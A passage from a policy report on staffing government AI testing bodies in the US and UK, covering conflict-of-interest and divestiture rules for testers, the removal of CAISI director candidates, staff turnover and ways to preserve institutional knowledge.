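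An agency can also waive the ban for an individual, but only when the financial interest is "not substantial", according to the archived guide *Remedies for Financial Conflicts of Interests*. Another archived guide, *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, says agencies generally consider a waiver only when neither recusal nor a sale is reasonable. A tester with $2 million in Anthropic shares would be a poor candidate for a waiver. The agency can instead order an employee with a substantial conflict to sell the shares.

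### Looking for the next job

Section 208 also covers prospective employers. Once a tester starts negotiating with Google about a job, the law treats Google's financial interests as the tester's own. According to US Department of Agriculture guidance for its staff, merely seeking a job can require recusal. A tester who writes to Google about a job in month 20 of a two-year term should therefore tell an ethics official and stop testing Google's models.

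Another criminal law, section 207, applies after the tester leaves. It permanently bars former employees from representing a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a substantial part. It does not generally stop them from joining the company or advising it behind the scenes. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. The law therefore does little about a tester who goes easy on a company in the hope of a job there, if the two have not yet been in contact about one.

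### Private shares and unvested equity

Listed shares are the easiest to deal with because the owner can sell them on any trading day. Under the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile in February 2026, an employee may keep up to $15,000 of stock in a listed company, such as Microsoft, and still work on a matter involving that company. The exemption does not cover private shares, so an engineer with even $500 of stock in a private developer could not test that developer's models.

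Private shares can also be very hard to sell. The company may have to approve the buyer, and it may let staff sell only at occasional events it organises. A stock market listing would eventually solve both problems, although companies typically make staff wait about six months after listing before they sell. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a listing in June and that OpenAI was preparing its own. It put Anthropic's possible valuation close to $2 trillion. A recruit told to sell just before such a listing might give up a lot of money.

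Unvested equity is a promise of shares that staff receive only if they stay long enough. It often takes the form of restricted stock units, each of which becomes a share on a set date. The potential conflict begins when the employee receives the units, even if they vest years later. The units do not qualify for the $15,000 exemption because they are not yet shares.

| Holding | Small-holding exemption | Ways to remove the conflict | Tax deferral on a forced sale |
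|---|---|---|---|
| Listed shares | Up to $15,000 | Sell | Yes, on capital gains |
| Private shares | None | Sell, if the company allows it | Yes, on capital gains |
| Unvested stock units | None | Give them up, or have the company vest them early and then sell | Not on value taxed as ordinary income |

Staff who resign usually lose their unvested units, which ends the conflict of interest but can cost them a lot of money. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns in September 2026, two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon was not leaving for a government job, but a CAISI recruit who resigned at the same point would have lost just as much. A hiring manager should ask about vesting dates before setting a start date, because a two-month delay could be worth more to the recruit than a year's federal salary.

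The company could instead let the units vest early so that the recruit can sell the shares. If the units vest after the recruit joins the government, the company may be illegally adding to a federal salary. Early vesting worth more than $10,000 can also bar the recruit from matters involving the company for two years, the whole of a two-year term. The recruit is usually safe if the company already had a policy of vesting units early for departing employees and does not treat those entering government better than others.

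### What a certificate of divestiture is worth

A forced sale can bring a large tax bill. If a recruit sells shares that cost $100,000 for $2 million, the gain is $1.9 million. The federal tax on that gain would be $452,200, before any state tax, at a rate of 23.8%, which combines the top rate of 20% on long-term gains with a 3.8% tax on investment income.

A certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics lets the recruit defer this tax by putting the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. To defer the whole tax, the recruit has to reinvest the full $2 million, not just the gain, because the law taxes the gain to the extent that the sale price exceeds the cost of the new investments (Counsel Stack, *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*). A recruit who reinvested $1.5 million and spent the other $500,000 on a house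 would owe tax on $500,000 of the gain, or $119,000.

A recruit has to get the certificate before selling. In the regulation's example, a nominee who sold shares straight after a Senate hearing could not get a certificate later. A conscientious recruit who sells everything before starting work could therefore lose the deferral. It is better to join, avoid work involving the company's models, get the certificate and then sell.

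The certificate covers only capital gains, which excludes much of what AI companies pay their staff. When a stock unit vests, the employee normally owes income tax on the share's value that day, and only later growth counts as a capital gain. In the regulation's example, a Commerce Department employee cannot get a certificate because the profit on shares acquired through stock options counts as ordinary income. Special government employees, who work no more than 130 days a year, cannot get one either.

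Deferral is also worth much less than $452,200, because the tax eventually comes due. Suppose the recruit invests the $2 million in a fund that grows 10% over two years, then sells at the same tax rate.

| | With a certificate | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the first sale | $0 | $452,200 |
| Amount invested | $2,000,000 | $1,547,800 |
| Value after two years | $2,200,000 | $1,702,580 |
| Tax on the second sale | $499,800 | $36,838 |
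| Money left | $1,700,200 | $1,665,742 |

The certificate leaves the recruit about $34,500 better off, and it would be worth more to someone who kept the fund for 20 years. But it doesn't make up for the growth the recruit misses by selling. If the AI company's shares doubled in those two years, the original holding would have been worth $4 million, $1.8 million more than the fund. The pay cut from Anthropic's lowest red team salary to CAISI's highest comes to about $246,000 over the same period. For people with a lot of equity, the duty to sell can matter far more than the pay cut.

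### Britain's rules

Britain leaves more to managers' judgement. Under the Civil Service Management Code, staff must declare shares that they or their close family own if their official position would let them benefit those interests. They must then follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling the shares. AISI can therefore tell a scientist to sell or choose a milder remedy. Britain seems to have no equivalent of the certificate of divestiture, so a scientist who sold might have to pay capital gains tax at once.

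A company can also lend an employee to the civil service on secondment, usually for up to two years, and remain their employer. The secondee must follow civil service standards of conduct but expects to return to the company. That would be a poor arrangement for someone judging the company's own model, though it may be acceptable for a specialist in office software.

Britain is stricter about the jobs people take after leaving government. In 2025, its Business Appointment Rules required senior civil servants to get approval for outside jobs they took within two years of leaving. More junior staff needed approval for one year in some cases, such as when they had dealt with the new employer or seen its competitors' commercial secrets. That would probably cover many AISI testers, who see several companies' models before release. A department could impose a waiting period or limit what the person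 did in the new job.

These rules cover something section 207 largely misses, the value of a tester's knowledge to a rival developer. But they depend heavily on former officials' cooperation, and a long waiting period would deter people who plan to serve for two years and return to industry. A short ban on working on products that compete with those they tested would hurt recruitment less than a ban on joining the company at all.

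### Keeping a company job during Tech Force

Tech Force has much looser rules on company ties. Some of its managers come from partner companies, which numbered about 30 in January 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). These managers become full-time government employees while on leave. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said at the launch that they would not have to sell their stock, as Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reported. OPM planned to recruit more than 100 such managers, and the partners included Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

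Section 209, which bans outside pay for federal work, might have applied to stock units that vested while new hires were on leave from their companies. Kupor (2026) argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that nearly everyone the government wanted from industry had substantial deferred pay, and that making them forfeit it would be "unworkable". In March 2026, government lawyers concluded in the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* that units awarded for earlier work could generally continue to vest, because the company was not paying for the government service.

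This is based on a hypothetical employee who receives stock units in December 2024 that vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years. The employee joins an agency for 12 months in January 2026, and four of the 12 instalments, or a third of the award, vest in that time. If the award were worth $600,000, the employee would receive $200,000 of company stock while in government, slightly more than CAISI's maximum salary.

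The lawyers' first condition was that a company should make any discretionary stock awards before deciding whom to nominate. It also should not give people on government leave better benefits, such as longer health insurance coverage, than people on leave for comparable reasons. A new award during the government job could break the law in some circumstances.

CAISI should be wary of relying on this opinion. The lawyers assumed a large listed company with many kinds of customers and an employee who did not make policy and stayed out of every matter affecting the company. They did not consider stock units at start-ups. OpenAI was a Tech Force partner but not a listed company, so its staff may not fit these assumptions. They also suggested that a company with an unusually strong relationship with an agency might avoid sending staff there, although the law would not require this. The developers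 that give CAISI early access to their models have such a relationship.

The opinion also left section 208 aside, because OPM had asked the lawyers to assume that recusal would address it. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW "That's where the danger is" and said that advising on AI while owning AI stock would have been "a no-go" in the Bush administration. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked whether participants would work for the public or try to steer government decisions towards their employers. Kupor would not rule out the risk of conflicts (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*).

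In June 2026 Kupor reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of stock in Robinhood, an investment company and Tech Force partner. CREW's *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor's potential financial conflicts of interest*, published that August, called for an official investigation. The complaint does not establish that he broke the law. CREW also said it was unclear what safeguards would apply when Tech Force participants returned to companies, which OPM could answer by publishing its rules.

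Working in government while on leave from a company seems reasonable for a manager who modernises a benefits website and whose work doesn't involve the company's products. CAISI should not allow this arrangement for testers. A tester who expects to return to OpenAI next January, and receives its stock every quarter until then, will struggle to persuade anyone that a favourable finding about OpenAI is impartial.

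### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. It dropped Burns within days.

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, Burns's most recent employer. In February President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, as PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported. The company had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk. By April, however, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model.

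According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Post reported that he was asked to resign.

The Commerce Department did not give that reason. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Its spokesman announced that Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, would become director and praised Fall's "scientific leadership".

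The accounts also differ on whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell wrote that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department chose Fall. An earlier version of Mitchell's article had said Burns would leave CAISI. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) repeated the onboarding version in July, when Fall resigned. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote that Burns had been "ousted just four days into his tenure". In a letter to the commerce secretary, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Khanna asked for the specific justification. Both versions may be true, because new federal employees often spend their first days on onboarding.

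The Post's explanation is more convincing. It fits the dispute with Anthropic, while the Commerce Department never explained what had changed since it chose Burns. Khanna's letter adds little independent support because it cites the Post's report.

A financial conflict would have been easier to handle. If Burns owned Anthropic shares, the department could have told him to sell them. It could have asked his deputy to oversee tests of Anthropic's models for the first year, which the impartiality rule might have required anyway. Recusal is more awkward for a director than for an engineer, because the director answers for all of the centre's results, but the department could have weighed that before it chose Burns. The department did not mention shares or a refusal to recuse himself in its published statement.

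Selling shares does not resolve distrust of a candidate's former employer. A candidate from Anthropic could now follow every instruction from the ethics office and still lose the post because the White House had quarrelled with the company. Some good candidates will presumably not take that risk. CAISI can reduce it by getting any political approval it needs before the candidate resigns from a company, sells shares or moves house. Burns's work at Anthropic was well known, and someone should have raised it before the department offered him the job.

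### Doubts about Paul Christiano

In March 2024, VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that NIST scientists and other staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the agency's US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as people intend, before founding the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Staff reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

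The report relied on anonymous sources, so it is hard to tell how many people objected or how serious their threats were. The Commerce Department appointed Christiano the institute's head of AI safety that April, and no wave of resignations seems to have followed.

The reported objection to Christiano was about his beliefs, while the one to Burns was about a company. Neither was mainly about money, so selling shares would not have resolved either one. Doubts about a tester's beliefs can be reasonable, because someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may read an ambiguous result as a warning, while someone who finds the idea silly may dismiss it.

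CAISI can guard against both errors by writing down in advance what test result would count as dangerous and asking a colleague with different views to check the interpretation. These steps matter most where the test requires judgement. A model passes a hacking challenge if it finds the hidden string, whatever the tester believes, but experts can honestly disagree about whether a chatbot's biology advice would help an attacker.

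### How strict to be

The best argument for making testers sell their shares is that a developer unhappy with a result will look for reasons to discredit it, and a tester's stock in a rival would be one. Section 208 may not always stop a tester who owns OpenAI stock from testing Anthropic's models, because a bad result for Anthropic might not affect OpenAI directly and predictably enough for the section to apply. CAISI should therefore ask testers to sell their shares in every developer whose models it tests, including developers whose models they do not test themselves.

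Requiring new hires to sell their shares in AI companies shrinks the pool of candidates. It is difficult to say by how much, because nobody seems to have published how many AI experts turn down government jobs for this reason. The America First Policy Institute would avoid the problem with a reserve of technologists who work for the government part-time and keep their company jobs. The reserve could help agencies adopt AI, but it would suit CAISI badly because Section 208 would keep reservists away from matters affecting their employers. As special government employees, they also could not get certificates of divestiture if they had to sell other shares.

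Testers who have sold their shares in a company may still share its assumptions, have close friends there or hope to return. These ties can lead to capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. A government could ban testers from working for developers for several years after they leave, but few people on a two-year term would accept that. The government would do better to hire some testers from universities and security firms, and to have people from different backgrounds check each important result.

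Keeping new hires away from their former employers' models is harder on a small team. Suppose CAISI has ten testers, with two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and four from universities. If they all avoid their former employers' models for a year, eight people can still test each company's models. But if a biology team has three members and two come from Anthropic, only one can test Anthropic's models, and nobody else on the team can check that person's work. In that case CAISI should give one of the two former Anthropic employees written permission to help and ask an outside specialist to review the result.

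Some recruits will own shares in a private AI company and be unable to sell them yet. CAISI could still hire them to maintain evaluation software or study test methods, as long as they stay out of matters affecting that company until they sell. It should be more lenient about past employment than about shares, because what someone learned at an AI company is often the reason for hiring them.

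## Keeping staff and preserving what they know

A testing body can spend most of a year recruiting an expert, getting them cleared and dealing with their shares, and then lose them two years later. It then has to protect its institutional memory, meaning the methods, judgement, records and contacts that let an organisation keep working after individuals leave.

### What a tester takes away

When an engineer leaves, the agency keeps the test software but may lose the reasons for its design. Suppose a CAISI engineer lets every model try a hacking challenge 50 times and counts a pass if any attempt works. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt will pass about 92% of the time. After the engineer leaves, a successor cuts the limit to 10 attempts to save computing power. The next model has a 10% chance per attempt, twice as high, but passes only about 65% of the time. Someone comparing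 the two scores without knowing about the change could conclude that models were becoming less dangerous. A note explaining why the engineer chose 50 attempts could have prevented this.

Old results also need explaining, because a low score may mean that a model lacked the ability, refused to help, or couldn't use its tools due to a software fault. Getting a model to show its full ability, which testers call elicitation, takes skill, and perhaps only the people who ran the test know how hard they tried.

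Part of an agency's relationship with developers is set out in written agreements, which can outlast the staff who arranged them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI, oversaw its agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Those agreements were still in force in May 2026, 15 months after Kelly left, though the two sides had renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. But a new tester can't learn from a memorandum whom to call when a model behaves strangely the day before its release, or whether that person will answer frankly.

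### Turnover at CAISI

Kelly left on February 5, 2025, about a year after her appointment and 16 days after President Trump took office. The timing suggests that the change of government contributed to her departure, but Insurance Journal gives no reason. That month the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees across NIST. There seems to be no public count of how many people at the institute lost their jobs.

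| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kelly leaves; the administration plans job cuts at NIST |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI |
| April 2026 | The Commerce Department drops Collin Burns within days and appoints Chris Fall |
| May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then deletes the announcement |
| June 2026 | Administration officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews |
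| July 2026 | Fall resigns; NIST's director becomes acting head |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano, a senior adviser, joins the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| October 2026 | News emerges of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House |
| November 2026 | CAISI still has no permanent director |

Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary" and that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, had already been reviewing candidates. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Representative Ro Khanna wrote that the White House "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Burns. The evidence that Fall was ousted is thin, because Khanna elsewhere in the letter describes a resignation and cites Axios for it. Either way, CAISI lost two directors in one spring and summer.

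Raman had run NIST for only three weeks when he took on CAISI as well. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that there still wasn't one. The vacancy probably hurts recruitment. In Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, an AI policy expert close to the administration said CAISI needed a leader who was "technical, politically savvy and a big enough name" to attract the right technical experts.

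Turnover below the director is much harder to measure. Gold put the staff at roughly 30 in late August 2026, and ABC News mentioned departures without giving a number. Six resignations from a staff of 30 would be a fifth of the centre.

A count of resignations would also miss some losses. Christiano worked at CAISI and its predecessor under both administrations, so he was one of the few senior people who could compare the newest models with those of 2024 from his own experience. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, the foundation announced that he would recuse himself from all model evaluations and from everything to do with OpenAI. It described him as still a senior technical adviser at CAISI, although Gold had already called him a former one. Even if he kept the title, CAISI lost his help with evaluations, which are its main work.

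### Who stopped CAISI publishing

CAISI seems to have gone quiet because of White House instructions rather than the turnover. According to Gold, the White House asked CAISI in May to delete its announcement because it would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while it put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Fall was director throughout and resigned only afterwards.

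CAISI still published some research after the halt began. In July, it and Britain's AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In August, Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had directed it to study both in its AI plan. ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November.

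In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI, according to the report that Reuters cited. The three senior staff due to move would report to them. A White House official attributed the White House's closer control to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration will alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes, while others think the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money. A well-established director might have resisted some of the White House's control, but no one has produced evidence that the vacancy caused it.

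The halt in publishing makes turnover more damaging. A published report records a method, a date and a result where any successor can find them, and outsiders can point out errors. Without published reports, CAISI depends on its internal files and the memories of the staff who wrote them. Some scientists may also leave because they cannot publish, though none has given that reason publicly.

### Turnover at AISI

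AISI has also lost many of its early leaders. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create it, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Several others have left since.

| Person | Post at AISI | Left | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | August 2025 | A more senior post in AISI's parent department |
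| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | August 2026 | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | 2026 | Resolution, a new research organisation |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | By autumn 2026 | University of Oxford, where he already worked |
| Brigit Goebelbecker | Strategy principal | October 2026 | Cooperative AI Foundation, as chief executive |

Irving explained in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons. He called AISI his favourite job to date and promised to keep advising it. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, describes him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligence. Gal had held the two jobs at once, according to Christ Church, his Oxford college. AISI now lists him as a former research director but doesn't say when he stopped.

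AISI's director changed twice in about a year, but most of its senior posts went to people who already knew the institute. Ilott was promoted to a post with responsibility for AISI, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Beaumont came from outside. His successor, Henry de Zoete, had led the creation of AISI as the prime minister's adviser in 2023. Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, had worked there since before it became AISI and had led its research and evaluation teams, according to the government's profile, *Nate Burnikell*, although UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) presented him as a new recruit. Jade Leung, previously chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet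 Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

AISI's careers and About pages don't give an attrition rate. Former staff are easy to find, including a tester who now presents the 80,000 Hours podcast and a risk adviser who, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, now runs research programmes at an American nonprofit. But a dozen departures would be unremarkable at an institute with about 200 staff. AISI and CAISI could each show how well they retain experts by publishing how many technical staff left each year, how long they had stayed and what kind of employer they joined.

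### Why people leave

The causes matter because each calls for a different response. Fixed terms are the most predictable, since an agency that hires someone for two years knows the leaving date from the first day and has no good reason to be unprepared. Rajkumar and Irving each left after about two years, though no fixed term was mentioned, so an informal tour of duty may last about as long.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether someone left over pay or because of a company's offer, and people who leave for money tend to give other reasons. None of the five people in the AISI table went straight to an AI company, which is mildly encouraging given AISI's salaries. However, these were senior people with reputations of their own, and an engineer who leaves for a company may not announce it. Kelly joined Anthropic later in 2025, but it is unclear whether she had an offer when she resigned.

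According to the most convincing account, Burns was removed for political reasons, and politics may also have hastened the departures of Kelly and Fall. Neither higher pay nor a longer contract would have kept Burns. Dismissals are a different problem because they can remove many people at once, as the plan to cut NIST's probationary staff could have done.

Promotion causes turnover too, but the government keeps the expertise. Ilott and Leung took wider roles in which they could still help AISI. An attrition rate that counted them the same as someone who moved to California would overstate AISI's losses.

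### Size and steady money

AISI grew from dozens of staff to hundreds in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. It has £66 million a year and what its AI Security Institute About page calls "long-term resourcing commitments". Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year in base funding. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Because the loan covers only two years, managers can hardly rely on it to promise anyone a long career.

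A larger team is less likely to lose all its knowledge at once, even if its members leave at the same rate. If each tester has a 50% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, a biology team of two has a 25% chance of losing both members, along with everything they knew but hadn't written down. A team of five has about a 3% chance of losing everyone. Assuming that departures are independent understates the risk for CAISI, because job cuts and political disputes can push several people out together.

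Growth can also leave an organisation with few people who remember how its early tests worked. If AISI had fewer than 100 staff two years ago and has about 200 now, at least half of its current staff joined within the past two years, even if nobody left.

AISI's results look better from outside. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. This would make sense if a larger and steadier body does better work, but it doesn't prove it, because CAISI may have passed on findings that the companies didn't publish. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards, and Transformer rates the centre's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's main problem in 2026 may have been that officials ignored or silenced its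 experts.

Even AISI has not been fully stable. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed it, and the government's *AI Security Institute* page now places it in the Cabinet Office. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI" and equivalent to three generations of leading models. In August, de Zoete replaced Beaumont as AISI's director.

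### Rotation or permanence

Tarassenko's estimate is also a good argument for rotation. At three generations a year, someone who left a company two years ago has missed the development of about six. New recruits bring recent knowledge of how developers train and protect their models, and can be useful almost at once. In his first few days, Irving was asked to check the technical wording of the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Short terms also attract people who would never accept a government career, and those who leave may spread what they learned. Irving was still recruiting for AISI in the essay announcing his departure.

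Supporters of rotation add that it reduces capture, because testers who deal with the same company for ten years may grow reluctant to embarrass it. Whether it does depends on where their replacements come from. Irving arrived from Google DeepMind believing that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He later called that "a bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders". He thinks safety teams at these companies pursue a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. If a testing body fills every vacancy from the same three companies, each new group may arrive with the same narrow view just as the last group is outgrowing it. Testers on short terms must also look for their next job sooner, and a developer may be the obvious employer.

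The case for permanent posts is strongest for work that builds up over time. At first, about 80% of Irving's technical advice was on one narrow subject, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, 80% of it was spread across most of AISI's research teams. Someone on a one-year term would probably have left before becoming that useful. Irving also found that officials gave AISI more freedom as it produced results, and a newcomer cannot bring that kind of trust.

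Long service also has drawbacks. A permanent expert's technical skills can go stale, and an agency may struggle to move someone whose methods are out of date. Regular training and occasional spells at a university would help. A sensible testing body would therefore keep permanent staff for measurements that run for years and for relations with developers, and use shorter terms for specialists and new methods. The right proportions are less clear, and neither government seems to have tested them.

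### Ten posts on two-year terms

In a team of ten testers who each stay exactly two years, an average of five leave every year. If each replacement needs six months to learn the work, training uses up 30 of the team's 120 months of staff time each year, so the team does the work of about seven and a half fully trained people.

The real figure is lower because posts stand empty between hires. If each vacancy lasts 101 days, the average time to make a federal hire, the trained share falls to about two-thirds. The table shows how the share would rise if staff stayed longer.

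| Length of stay | Leavers a year, if replaced at once | Trained share, no gap | Trained share, 101-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 | 75% | 66% |
| 3 years | 3.3 | 83% | 76% |
| 4 years | 2.5 | 88% | 82% |

Shortening the learning period can help as much as keeping staff longer. If good records and familiar tools cut it from six months to three, a team on two-year terms would also reach 88% with no gaps between staff, the same gain as doubling everyone's stay. This doesn't require anyone to turn down a company's offer, but the team would still lose five people a year and their contacts.

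Start dates also matter, because if all ten testers join in one hiring drive, all ten leave in the same month and nobody remains to explain their work. Hiring five each year means the other five always have at least a year's experience. Even then, nobody on the team has been there for more than two years, so a minister who asks whether models have become more dangerous since 2023 will get an answer from people who never ran the 2023 tests. Making two of the ten posts permanent would fix that and cut the number of leavers to four a year.

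### Making people stay longer

Minimum stays are hard to enforce. The AI Security Institute's cyber vacancy asked for people who could join for at least 24 months. When the institute advertised for a director in June 2026, it set a "minimum assignment duration of 3 years" but explained that this was an expectation that bound neither side. Such a request probably screens out applicants who already plan to leave after a year, but it will not keep someone with a sick parent or an offer of four times the salary. American agencies can also pay an incentive in return for an agreed period of service, which gives employees a financial reason to finish the term.

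Senior technical grades allow good scientists to be promoted who would otherwise have to become managers. AISI's advert describes the director and the chief research officer as equal co-leaders, with the research officer in charge of science. This gives a researcher a top job and means one leader can stay when the other leaves. But it is only one post for more than 100 technical staff, and the ordinary pay scale still stops at £145,000. A few well-paid posts for senior testers, with no duty to manage large teams, would do more to keep the people who know the evaluations best.

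CAISI also needs protection from sudden political decisions. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write its role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. Legal status might reassure recruits that the centre will still exist in three years. But it would not by itself stop a president from replacing the director or withholding a report. Congress would have to add rules on both to prevent a repeat of what happened in 2026.

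### Keeping the knowledge when people go

Overlapping terms are probably the best value. If every leaver spent a month working beside a successor, a ten-person team that lost five people a year would pay for five extra months of work. At CAISI's top salary, this would cost about $82,000 a year, less than 1% of its basic budget. Managers would have to start recruiting more than four months before the leaver's last day, and would need permission to fill a post that was not yet empty. They would have to start even earlier for jobs that require Top Secret clearance.

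Keeping written records takes time but little money. For each evaluation, testers should write down the exact model version, the number of attempts, the instructions and tools they gave the model, anything that went wrong, and why they interpreted the result as they did. They should also keep the model's raw output. Companies withdraw old models, so a tester's successor may be unable to repeat the test and have to rely on the record. The best way to check a record is to give it to a newcomer and see whether they can run the evaluation without asking the person who wrote it. The results matter most before a big release, but busy teams will be tempted to skip this work then.

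Open-source tools preserve methods outside the organisation as well as inside it. AISI publishes Inspect, its evaluation framework, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety nonprofits across the world have adopted its in-house tools. A recruit who used Inspect at a university can start contributing sooner, and outside programmers can help maintain it if the staff who wrote it leave. But a shared framework provides only the software for running tests. Testers have to keep many of the questions secret, because developers could train on them or an attacker could learn from them, so the most sensitive knowledge still depends on internal records.

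The British and American bodies could also back each other up. In 2025 their governments promised to exchange staff between the two institutes, and the joint work on Kimi K3 shows they can test a model together. If both ran a common set of tests on every major model, AISI would still have a comparable series of results after a bad year at CAISI. Secrecy rules would limit this, especially for work that draws on intelligence.

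Former staff can answer questions that written records don't cover. Irving's continuing role as an adviser is a good model, since AISI can ask him why a team made a particular choice two years ago. This arrangement works less well when someone joins a developer or its board. Christiano's recusal from evaluations protects CAISI's independence, but it also means his colleagues can't ask him for help with a new model. An agency should therefore hold a long exit interview with everyone before they leave, but ask for contact details and a few paid days of work a year only from those whose next job allows it.

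Congress may make it easier to keep staff who joined for a short term. A new House bill associated with Representative James Walkinshaw would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Its sponsor wants to "open the door" to longer service for people in programmes such as Tech Force.

The bill would help most with fellows who already want to stay and have proved they can do the work. Their managers could keep a trained tester instead of spending 101 days filling a vacancy and six months teaching a replacement. The bill wouldn't change pay, and CAISI would still need money for the post. Congress also has little time to pass it, because it appeared in mid-November 2026 and will otherwise lapse in early January. CAISI can already use direct hire to offer a qualified fellow a permanent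 job, provided it gives public notice, and it would do well to start at least six months before the fellowship ends.
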